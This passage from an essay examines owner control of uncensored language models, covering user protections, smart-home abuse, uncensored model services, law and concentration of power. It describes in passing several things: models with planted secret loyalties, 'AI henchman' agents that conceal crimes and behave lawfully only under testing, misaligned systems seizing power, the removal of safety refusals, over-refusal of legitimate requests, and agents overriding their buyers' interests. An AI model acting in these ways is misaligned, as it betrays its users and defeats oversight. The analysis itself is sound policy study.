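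His tentative remedy was a "user override". A customer in an internet café presses a few keys, and a small trusted program freezes the café's operating system and starts one she has brought. When she leaves, it deletes her files and restores the café's system. This prevents the café from spying on her and her from leaving a virus behind.

For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a button that suspends the owner's system prompt. The letting agency could fairly object that tenants would then use its server for unrelated tasks such as homework. Users would also have trouble trusting the button, because Doctorow's scheme needs a program that reliably reports what the computer is running, and a tenant typing into a web page doesn't have one. She could ask the model what instructions it has, but the agency may have told it how to answer. Doctorow said the wider conflict "isn't a problem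 I know how to solve".

### An owner's control turned against the household

Research on smart homes has documented that some owners use their devices to abuse people they live with. Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, reviewed this research and concluded that the devices can give their owners "ultimate power" over intimate partners in the same household. They judged that such devices make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser.

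*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) describes 39 cases of partner abuse through smart devices, drawn from interviews with three victims and 17 people who support victims. Abusers checked the records of garage doors and alarm systems to find out when their partners came and went. One made the lights flicker so that his partner couldn't sleep, and another changed the code on a shared smart lock to lock his partner out. One used a smart speaker to learn when his partner would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. Another told his partner that his phone had no access to the video doorbell, but the doorbell's settings listed the phone as an authorised device.

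Most of these accounts are second-hand, and nearly all come from the American Midwest. Interviews also can't establish how common the abuse is. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* reports that 51% of more than 4,500 adults surveyed in Australia had experienced some form of abuse through technology, 37% of them from a current or former partner. The 51% includes abuse through phones and messages as well as smart devices. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that in Britain, referrals to a specialist technology team at the charity Refuge rose by 78% between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 financial years. Greater awareness may explain part of the rise.

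Abusers can often use a device's ordinary features without hacking anything, because they bought it, set it up in the home and are the registered account holder, as the researcher Leonie Tanczer explains in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*. For *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024) tested 13 popular devices by following the manufacturers' instructions. They found that the administrator could configure the devices to gain power over everyone else. One doorbell let its owner watch live video without turning on its lights. A home hub showed a warning while someone was watching through its camera but kept no record afterwards. The researchers recommend visible lists of who has access, a light or sound whenever a sensor is active, and logs that every user can read. *Still unsafe* attributes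 such weaknesses to designers who assumed a "harmonious household".

These studies examined cameras, locks and speakers, not privately run language models. But a home assistant like PewDiePie's Ajax, which handles email and a calendar, could combine many of the same powers, and it can also hold a conversation. A controlling husband who writes its system prompt could ask it to report on his wife's day and to assure her that nobody else sees what she types, so he wouldn't have to lie to her himself, as the man with the doorbell did. A cautious model might refuse these instructions, unless its refusals had been removed. Some developer limits therefore protect users from the owner, which people who object to limits on "my computer" rarely consider. But nobody has measured how often a cautious model would refuse in such a case, and a husband who reads the saved conversations doesn't need the model's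 help.

### Four protections a user might claim

A user could accept most of an owner's rules and still claim a few protections that the owner can't switch off. Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models include a list of this kind, which the company's business customers can't override. Four protections seem the most plausible:

- **Knowing that it is an AI:** a user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person gets a true answer.
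- **No deception against their interests:** the model may keep quiet on the owner's orders, but it doesn't tell users falsehoods that would harm them.
- **Help in an emergency:** if someone's life seems to be in danger, the model gives basic safety information or explains how to reach the emergency services.
- **Privacy:** users can find out who is able to read what they type.

An honest owner loses almost nothing if the chatbot admits it is a machine. The admission matters to users because they may confide in a person, or rely on a person's promise, when they wouldn't do so with a program. The objection is that it would interrupt fiction, since someone enjoying a romance with a pirate captain doesn't want to be told every few minutes that the captain is software. Requiring the admission only when a user sincerely asks solves most of these cases, because this user has agreed to the pretence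 and can end it. The rule is harder to apply to a young child, who may not understand what he has agreed to.

The difference between silence and lying matters most for businesses. If the letting agency's model won't discuss deposits, the tenant can ask someone else, but if it falsely tells her that she has lost her deposit, she may give up the money. A model can't easily judge what harms a user. A husband planning a surprise party wants the family assistant to lie to his wife about Saturday, and companies send their staff fake scam emails as training. These lies do little harm, but the model can't verify the owner's motives, and a controlling husband will also claim to be acting for his wife's good. Owners can reply that fraud is already illegal, but the law helps the tenant, who can sue the agency, more than it helps a wife who never discovers the lie.

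No owner has a good reason to stop a model from telling someone with chest pains to call an ambulance. Requiring a model to give this kind of information is a modest demand, but requiring it to contact someone itself is a much greater one. The practical objection is that models make mistakes. A model might repeatedly give an emergency number to a crime writer whose characters collapse. Even giving information could backfire. If a woman's husband reads the logs, a refuge's number in the conversation may put her in greater danger. A model that declines to discuss self-harm follows a common limit, but its refusal may leave the user no better off.

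Training a model can't give users privacy, because the software around it controls whether conversations are saved, and the model usually can't check. Owners also have reasonable grounds to keep records. A company may need them to investigate a security breach, and the parents of an eight-year-old may want to read what he has been discussing. A right to complete secrecy would prevent both, so it makes more sense to ask owners to tell users that their conversations can be read. Users who know this can decide what to type, though it helps less when an employee has to use the system anyway.

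A supporter of owner sovereignty could accept all four as duties of the owner and still want a model that obeys. On this view, an employer who reads private messages wrongs the worker, and the law should deal with the employer. This approach works reasonably well for a company with an address and a reputation to lose, but less well inside a home, where the user may not know anything is wrong and may be afraid to complain.

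### Businesses and hobbyists who serve altered models

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, some of them explicitly uncensored. It commissioned Dolphin's creator to make one from a 24-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, and reports that the result refuses 2.2% of the time. Subscribers get few refusals, but Venice chooses the models and runs the service, and under Hartford's argument subscribers have no claim against it. Unlike users of a closed model, a dissatisfied subscriber can run the commissioned model on their own computer. Volunteers have published 73 repackaged copies of it, and it needs only about 12 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

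Abliteration AI sells a similar service, mainly to businesses. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards at the end of August 2026. A spokesperson said its models still won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't", where "you" means the business that pays. These customers can write rules for when the system allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request.

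The home page illustrates these rules with sample requests. Some rules protect people, such as one that blocks requests for help harassing a co-worker and another that removes a patient's details before the model sees them. In another sample, a customer threatens to sue unless she gets an immediate refund, and the system rewrites her message in a civil tone. Staff may prefer the new version, but she might have needed the company to know that she was considering legal action. Unless the company told her, she wouldn't know that her words had changed. The samples are advertising, so they don't show how anyone actually uses the system.

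This is close to what Hartford calls composability, but businesses that build on the model don't have to add any rules. The company's documentation, *Policy Gateway*, describes the rules system as a paid add-on. A guide for developers, *Policy gateway backend guide (bring your own policy)*, promises end users fewer surprise refusals and clearer outcomes. A customer who doesn't buy the add-on may pass on a model with very few limits. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that the company was working on preventing violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company's co-founder argues that people who defend computer systems need to imitate attackers quickly. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compares altered models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm.

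Hobbyists can also serve their models to strangers. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications that 10a Labs studied, 110 refer to the messaging app Telegram, where programmers connect uncensored models to automated accounts for general chat, sexual roleplay or security work. Telegram labels these accounts as bots, but users can't easily learn whose computer is answering, and the bot's owner receives everything they send.

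People tend to tell companion services, which offer a simulated friend or lover, things they would tell almost nobody else. In 2024 a hacker stole data from one such site, Muah.AI, including about 1.9 million email addresses and many sexual prompts, some describing child abuse. A careless owner can therefore seriously harm users without meaning to.

Some owners don't know that they have users. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but people change this setting, for example to reach their model from a phone, and can open it to the internet by mistake. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries. Anyone who finds one can use the owner's hardware and electricity for free. Users can be at risk too. In 2025 another security company, UpGuard, found about 400 exposed systems running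 llama.cpp, 117 of which were leaking what people had typed into them.

### Where private use ends in law

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. Hartford's home user therefore has no deployer duties, while the letting agency does. The exclusion doesn't cover providers, who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name, even for free. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output as artificial in a form software can detect, though systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover these transparency duties.

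Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use deception to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. These rules give little protection to the woman whose husband runs the home assistant, because his use is personal. She would have to rely on ordinary criminal law. Brown and colleagues note that coercive control is an offence in England and Wales, and argue that device logs could help victims prove it.

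European data protection law has a similar exception for purely personal or household activity, and the EU's highest court has read it narrowly. In 2003 the court ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a home page, because an unlimited number of people could read them. An owner who stores strangers' conversations with a public Telegram bot would have trouble claiming the exception.

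The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claim can cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as the tenant's deposit. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as a manufacturer, and it can't escape liability through its terms of service, for example by telling customers that they are the originators of the output.

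The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model and earns nothing from it is probably exempt, while a company that builds the same model into a paid product could be liable for injuries. The model that Venice commissioned fits the exception less easily because a business paid for it, although anyone can download it for free. Claimants must also show that the product was defective, which depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts haven't yet decided how much safety a buyer may expect from a model advertised as uncensored.

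In the United States, New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and every three hours in a long conversation. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and requires disclosure when a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. It adds protections for users the operator knows to be minors and lets injured people sue. Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots, and neither exempts small operators. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026.

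| Situation | EU AI Act | EU Product Liability Directive | New York and California companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner chats alone at home | No deployer duties | No claim against the owner as manufacturer | No separate user to protect |
| Owner sets up an assistant for the family | Probably still personal use | Probably no claim | Unclear, since legislators had services in mind |
| Owner runs a free companion bot for strangers | Probably has to disclose that it is an AI | Probably excluded if nothing about it is commercial | Applies to users in those states |
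| Company sells access to a companion | Applies | Applies | Applies to users in those states |

The family case is the most awkward legally. California defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, so a father who installs a talking companion for his fifteen-year-old son arguably qualifies. Regulators are unlikely to pursue him. But the boy needs a helpline number at least as much as a paying customer does, and he is much less likely to get one if his father has chosen an altered model and left the system prompt blank.

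## Pure obedience and the concentration of power

A father who sets up a family assistant has power over one household, but a government or a large company could use the same kind of obedient model to do the work of thousands of employees. Some critics think this is the most dangerous consequence of owner sovereignty. Supporters reply that a few companies already decide what everyone's AI will do, and that people can protect themselves only by owning models that obey them.

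### What the owner says and what the owner wants

Owner sovereignty is closely related to intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to do what its principal wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed this as a definition of alignment in 2018, and later used the narrower term "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not how much it knows. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, when he prefers oranges, Christiano would still call it aligned because it is trying to please him.

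The definition doesn't require the person to want anything good. Christiano deliberately left that out to separate the problem of building an AI that tries to help from that of deciding what is right. Owner sovereignty turns his technical definition into a recommendation. A model that serves its owner and has no other limits is a pure case of intent alignment, since it considers other people's interests only if the owner wants it to.

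But what an owner says can differ from what he wants. Suppose a shopkeeper tells his model to get a bad review taken down. If the model does only what he says, it asks the website to remove the review and stops if the website declines. If it acts on his wider wishes, it may infer that he wants more customers and advise him to post a polite reply. But it might also conclude that he wouldn't mind if someone frightened the reviewer.

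Intent alignment is between literal obedience and the pursuit of everything the owner cares about. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on a forum for alignment researchers, gives the example of an employer who wants his parents looked after but doesn't intend his employee to do it. An assistant that pursued all his goals would go well beyond its job.

A model that follows instructions literally and one that acts on hints both serve only their owner's wishes, but the difference also affects who gets the blame. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who delegate wrongdoing seldom tell the delegate to break a rule. They name the result they want and avoid finding out how the delegate achieves it. With a literal model, the owner has to write the criminal instruction himself, which leaves evidence. A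 model that acts on hints lets him deny having ordered the crime, though it is also better placed to talk him out of sending an angry message he would regret.

### The loss of people who can refuse

The objection about power applies to both versions:

1. Anyone who wanted to do something large and wrong has so far needed many other people to help.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly, warn the victims or testify afterwards.
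3. Leaders know this, and it limits what they try to do.
4. A model that obeys only its owner can do these people's work and won't refuse for anyone else's sake.
5. So a leader who replaces them with such a model escapes that limit.
6. Therefore, if models obey whoever owns the machines, society loses a check on power, and the owners with the most machines gain the most from its loss.

History supports the early premises well. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops didn't attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, an auditor at the American telephone company WorldCom, and her team found and reported billions of dollars of false accounting that senior managers had hidden.

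People can refuse a leader's orders, but this check on power often fails. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. Dictators have also found plenty of willing staff. Still, the resignations in 1973 caused a public outcry that a quiet dismissal might not have.

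If a crime needs 100 helpers and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. With five helpers, it is about 77%. Real people embolden or frighten one another, so their choices are not independent, but a plan that needs fewer people is still generally safer for the person planning it.

This calculation also suggests that a model that refuses some requests is a poor replacement for a varied workforce. A hundred copies of it are more like one employee than a hundred, because they share weights and tend to refuse or comply with the same things. Anyone who finds a wording that gets one copy to comply can use it on all of them.

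O'Keefe and colleagues explain the fourth premise in most detail. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a source of risk. Such an agent might obey the speed limit while smuggling drugs to avoid a traffic stop, but it would break any law when the benefit exceeded the risk. It would also be a better accomplice than most humans, because it can't trade evidence for a shorter sentence, its owner may be able to erase its memory, and it might conceal its crimes from the owner so that he can truthfully claim ignorance.

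In one of their examples, a human prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner forges a doctor's note and stops the medicine that protects the man's eyesight. The damage is permanent, but the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the law doesn't treat the system as a person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. So the public can lose both the chance that somebody will refuse to commit a wrong and the power to punish it.

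Supporters of owner sovereignty can dispute the claim that obedient models would let a leader do without people. O'Keefe and colleagues describe future agents that match human experts at any task done on a computer, but soldiers still have to occupy buildings. Machines can also record every order, which human conspirators rarely do. But whoever owns the machines usually controls the records, and a leader who needs only soldiers has fewer people to persuade than one who also needs clerks, analysts and engineers.

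### Coups with an obedient workforce

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply this argument to the seizure of a state in *AI-enabled coups*. They think advanced AI could let a small group take power without the wide support that coups have needed, and they identify three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty:** leaders replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
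- **Secret loyalty:** someone builds AI systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve him, and other people then install them in important places.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else, for example to plan strategy or break into computers.

Singular loyalty is owner sovereignty on the scale of a government, and it is the danger critics usually have in mind. The other two dangers give supporters arguments for their view. A model with a secret loyalty betrays the person who runs it, which owner sovereignty condemns more plainly than most views do, and exclusive access is what Weidmann complained about. Davidson and his co-authors also don't assume the plotters would be politicians. The head of an AI company could use the company's own systems, so their argument doesn't justify letting a developer alone decide what AI will refuse. They recommend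 that developers train models not to assist with coups, let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several independent bodies.

These coup scenarios depend on an AI workforce that obeys the person attempting the coup. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that it would, arguing that such a leader would have to trust the systems with enormous power and could not easily use human staff to check them, which would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power. On this view the owner is also at risk. Intent alignment remains an unsolved technical problem, and once he has dismissed everyone who could refuse him, no one is left who might notice that his machines no longer do what he wants.

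### Agents that stay within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a compromise between an agent that obeys its owner and one that enforces its developer's values. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but refuses illegal orders, and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The second refusal matters in the shopkeeper's case, because the shopkeeper never asked anyone to threaten the reviewer. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to have a general disposition to follow the law rather than a short list of forbidden acts, since current models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability. They contrast Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares only about what the courts might do to him, with people who treat a legal rule as a reason to act in itself. An AI could follow the law as these people do without fearing punishment.

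Their proposal is more limited than its name suggests. They are unsure which laws such an agent should follow, but think the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter much more than obscure rules. They accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. They think the case for the requirement is strongest where agents use government power, and are unsure when it is justified anywhere else. The proposal is mainly aimed at orders like the one in one of their stories, where a future president who is behind in the polls secretly tells a military team of AI agents to kill her opponent.

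People who dislike developer limits have some reason to prefer this approach. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) imagines an agent that buys what its user asked for, within the limits he set, but chooses a seller that opposes animal cruelty because the agent picked up that value in training. The developer has put its own idea of harmlessness ahead of the buyer's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* concludes that agents should be loyal to their principals except where an action would break the law. That rule would prevent this interference but still allow an agent to refuse the president's order.

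Supporters of law-following AI also argue that laws make better limits than a company's moral views. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that democratic legislatures passed the laws and that they come from a small set of recognised sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions. Laws also tend to be more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about them. Nobody has comparable authority to settle what a developer's idea of harmlessness requires.

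In reply to the proposal, participants at the workshop pointed out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that legislators wrote many rules expecting officials to enforce them only sometimes. Someone must also decide whether an agent should read a statute by its exact words or by its purpose. Some participants thought that ordinary liability could control companies well enough, but few disputed that liability would restrain government AI agents less than it restrains human officials. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing legal bodies that have duties without being full legal persons, which supports the proposal, but doubts that training can make compliance reliable, since an agent might follow the law during testing and break it later.

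Readers of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, asked whether law is the right way to tell an AI what we want from it. He replied that he meant some defined set of human rules, not every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that follow the law than among ones that ignore it.

The strongest doubt about law-following agents comes from countries where the law itself is unjust. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. A workforce of strictly law-following agents would have carried out much of what came next, whereas human clerks could at least have obstructed it, for example by losing files. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that constitutional law is harder to change than ordinary statutes, but a ruler who controls the courts can change that too. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports a version of this problem in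 existing language models, which refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A dissident who wants help getting round a censor would do better with an uncensored model at home, which supports the case for owner sovereignty.

### The case for spreading obedient models

Supporters think critics have misunderstood where the danger comes from, because someone always decides what a model will refuse. If its owner doesn't, its developer does, or a government that can pressure the developer, and there are only a few leading developers. Weidmann told NPR that "there's too much power in AI", and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". He was working to keep Heretic available in case websites such as Hugging Face deleted altered models.

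His argument depends on the claim that the powerful can escape the limits without Heretic. A developer has its own weights and can make a version without refusals, and developers sometimes switch off safeguards for people they select, as they did for the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. If he is right, refusals would restrain teachers and novelists but not ministries or developers, and a rule meant to prevent abuse of power would mostly restrict people who have little of it.

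O'Keefe and colleagues quote two people who make the same case more broadly. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the safest way to avoid totalitarianism is to leave individuals free and scrutinize governments heavily, because a new technology in private hands helps people pursue many different ends. The programmer Jeremy Howard expects most people to use powerful models "to create, and to protect".

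Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries about AI itself as well as about who controls it. *My techno-optimism* (2023) describes nine informal polls he ran on Twitter. In all nine, most people preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by a single group, whether a company, a government or an international body. His followers aren't a random sample, but the result suggests that distrust of monopoly extends beyond people who want AI quickly. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, and to avoid handing control to one central authority.

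George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, has also argued that people should fear a small group with powerful AI more than AI that everyone has. His company, tiny corp, sells computers for running AI models, and its stated aim is to make a petaflop of computing power (a million billion calculations per second) an ordinary commodity. Heretic gives everyone an obedient model but no additional computing power. Hotz's company at least addresses the hardware, which may matter more.

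### One model, unequal hardware

To test both arguments, imagine a town with 1,000 households and one company. They all use the same open-weight model with its refusals removed, so every copy is equally obedient. Each household's computer runs one copy, and the company's data centre runs 9,000.

The households together have 10% of the copies. If every household bought a second computer, their share would rise only to 18%. The gap is probably wider in practice, because models that fit on home computers tend to be weaker than those in data centres. Before AI, the company would have had to persuade 9,000 people to work for it, some of them from the town, but now it needs only a few technicians.

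So giving everyone an obedient model doesn't give everyone equal power. Supporters can reply that the fair comparison is with the alternatives. Suppose the company might use its copies to break into the households' computers, and compare what happens under different limits:

| Whose copies refuse to help with an attack | Company's copies available to attack | Households' copies available to attack |
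|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone's | 0 | 0 |
| Only the households' | 9,000 | 0 |
| Only the company's | 0 | 1,000 |

Critics want every copy of a model to refuse harmful requests, while Weidmann feared that only households' copies would. Both can be right, because the first arrangement easily turns into the second. Removing a model's safety training is cheap, so a company that intends to attack won't keep the refusals unless outsiders can check. Without such checks, a ban on uncensored models would mainly restrict the households that obey it. The dispute between critics and supporters therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can hold large owners to the limits, which has little to do with how a model behaves on a home computer.

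### When defence is cheaper than attack

The outcome also depends on how hard it is to attack. Suppose one defending copy, which looks for weaknesses in a computer and repairs them, can hold off ten attacking copies. If the company spreads its 9,000 copies evenly, each household faces nine, and they all hold. But the company can instead use all 9,000 to defeat one household at a time. The households can avoid this by sharing every repair their copies make. Then 1,000 defenders face 9,000 attackers, and the town is safe as long as each defender can hold off at least nine, which is the ratio of the company's hardware to the households'.

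| Attackers one defender can hold off | Company against households that share defences | One hostile household against a neighbour on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Households hold | Neighbour holds |
| 1 | Company wins | Neighbour just holds |
| 0.5 | Company wins easily | Neighbour loses |

Wide ownership protects the town only when defence is much easier than attack. When attack is easier, the company still wins, and the households can now attack one another. This fits Buterin's view that conditions favouring defence help free and decentralised societies survive. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer.

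Software may favour defenders more than most fields do, because one patch can protect every computer that installs it, although many people don't install patches promptly. Biology looks worse for defenders. An attacker who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed only once, while defenders may need vaccines for millions of people, and obedient models on home computers can't make vaccines, however many there are. Someone could therefore consistently favour wide ownership of models that are good at securing software and oppose it for models that are good at designing viruses.

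The number of large owners matters too. If three rivals with 3,000 copies each replaced the single company, an attacker among them would face 7,000 copies belonging to the other two and the households. If the defenders worked together, they would hold even if each copy could stop only half an attacker. Dividing the data centre among competitors protects the town far better than giving each household a second computer, which would still leave a single company ahead by 9,000 to 2,000. Competitors can also collude, or decide that the town isn't worth defending. Still, the example gives some support to Davidson and his co-authors' advice to share strong capabilities among independent bodies. It also means that supporters who care about concentrated power should care about competition between large owners at least as much as about Heretic.

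The example leaves out courts, elections and the police. Unlike the company, the town's residents can vote, and their models could help them read contracts, organise a campaign or bring a lawsuit. This is probably the most useful help a household could get from a single copy, and an ordinary model that still refuses some requests will provide nearly all of it. Votes, campaigns and lawsuits also depend on judges, officials and police officers who are willing to act against the company, so they work only while people hold those jobs or while the machines that replace them will also act against it.

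### Hobbyists and owners of large clusters

The argument about concentrated power applies mainly to governments and owners of large clusters of linked processors. Someone who removes the refusals from a model on a gaming computer never had a workforce that might have refused him, and one or two copies can't replace an army or a ministry. His use of the model may still harm a neighbour or a member of his family, but that is a separate objection with different evidence.

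There are two important exceptions. First, people can rent large amounts of computing power by the hour, so a wealthy person with a small computer can run thousands of copies for a week. Second, a popular altered model could carry a secret loyalty to the person who altered it, having been trained to favour him in some rare situation. Thousands of owners would then be running a model that served him while they believed it served only them. Owners who think developer limits are an intrusion have at least as much reason to fear this, and most of them download repackaged copies they have no practical way to check.

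No single rule works well for both hobbyists and government ministries. "A model should obey its owner" gives the hobbyist what he wants, but it also gives a ministry an unlimited supply of agents that will carry out any order. "A model should refuse illegal orders" restrains the ministry, if someone enforces it, but subjects the hobbyist to mistaken refusals for very little public benefit. A rule built into the weights can't treat the two differently either, because every copy has the same weights and the model learns where it is running mostly from text that the owner controls.

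A rule could instead depend on who runs the model. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who wants to use agents in high-stakes work, such as government, to show beforehand that the agents follow the law. They also mention technical means of keeping AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) considers a more drastic measure that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. It would apply to industrial-scale hardware, and Buterin wants a design that cannot switch off one owner's machines while leaving another's running, so that nobody can use it against a rival.

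The size of an owner's computer is an imperfect guide to how much power the owner has. Laptop-sized models have improved quickly without needing bigger laptops, so a hardware limit would soon allow much more capable models than intended. A police force might need only a small server, because its power comes from its authority to arrest people. A sensible rule would have to consider the owner's role as well as the number of copies of the model. Right-to-compute laws could make either kind of rule harder to pass, at least where it applies to private companies, since Montana's law protects a company's data centre under the same general standard as a home computer.

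Supporters could accept stricter rules for governments without giving up much. Hartford's argument is about a person and his own computer, and a minister doesn't own the ministry's computers. He controls them on behalf of the public, under laws that limit what he may do with them, so "it's my computer" was never a good reason for a government's model to obey him. A private company is a harder case because it does own its data centre. Supporters then have to choose between the property argument, which would let the company keep its 9,000 obedient copies, and Weidmann's argument, in which those copies are the problem.

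## Agents that act on the internet for their owner

An uncensored model in a chat window affects strangers only if its owner uses the answers. An agent connected to a browser, an email account or a command line can act without that step, placing orders, sending messages and changing files while its owner is asleep. Hartford's argument starts from "my computer", but much of what an agent does online happens on other people's computers, such as a shop's servers, and owning the machine at home gives nobody rights over those. The owner needs another reason why his agent may act there, and the most promising one comes from how engineers think about web browsers.

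### Browsers as agents of their users

Engineers call a browser a "user agent". The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, uses the term for any software that interacts with websites on its user's behalf. This includes browsers, some voice assistants and some generative AI systems. The TAG holds that user agents owe their users protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection means that simply visiting a page must be safe, so the page can't install software and learns as little as practical about the visitor. Honesty means explaining what is happening in terms the user is likely to understand. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the software's maker and everyone else.

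Robin Berjon, a technologist who has long worked on web standards, made the legal case for such duties in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put a client's interests first because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. Berjon argued that browsers are in a similar position, since almost everything a person does on the web passes through one. He also co-edited the W3C's privacy principles, from which the TAG took the first version of its list. *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"* (Doctorow, 2024) takes up the same theme. Google's payments to Apple and Mozilla to be their browsers' default search engine are an example of the conflicts of interest that a duty of loyalty is meant to control.

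A hosted agent can have the same conflicts. In November 2026 two users of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, sued the company in San Francisco. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, they allege that Perplexity kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched the collection off. No court has tested the claim. An owner who runs the whole agent at home doesn't have to worry about a company in the middle, which is the best reason to want a local agent.

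But the W3C's list gives owner sovereignty only limited support, because it defines loyalty as serving the user's interests, which can differ from his instructions. That loyalty also governs only the relationship between the user and the software, so even a loyal browser stops at a login page if its user has no password.

### The stand-in argument

The argument for the owner is that his agent acts on his behalf. He may read a public web page, buy a kettle, write to a councillor and post on a forum, and he may use tools to do so. Blind people use software that reads pages aloud and fills in forms for them. If an agent is one more such tool, it may do online whatever its owner may do, and a website's operator has no more right to ask about it than about the owner's keyboard. Perplexity's spokesman spoke of "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian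 Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other groups joined, warns against giving companies a "veto power" over how the public uses public pages.

Under this argument, the agent has only the permissions its owner already has. The argument also assumes that an act stays the same when software does it faster, more often or without disclosing that it is software, which is truer of some acts than others.

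The effect of scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, depends on its volume. A person who opens a page every 30 seconds reads 120 in an hour. An agent that requests ten a second reads 36,000, and the site pays to serve each one. Comparing kettles on five sites is ordinary shopping, but no owner could copy a whole catalogue in person every night. American courts have been reluctant to treat the copying of public pages as hacking. In a dispute over LinkedIn profiles, a federal appeals court sided at an early stage with hiQ, the company that had copied them, though a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to drop Oxylabs, a Lithuanian firm that allegedly scraped data for Perplexity, from a lawsuit by Reddit. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that the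 judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs merely because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes. The ruling lets the case continue without establishing that Oxylabs did anything wrong.

Purchases fit the stand-in argument best, because the owner spends his own money and the seller gets paid. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a contract that is binding even if no person reviewed it. An owner who wanted four kettles may be bound to buy 40 if his agent orders that many. Quantity can still matter, though, because a 2016 federal law forbids using software to get around ticket sellers' per-buyer limits.

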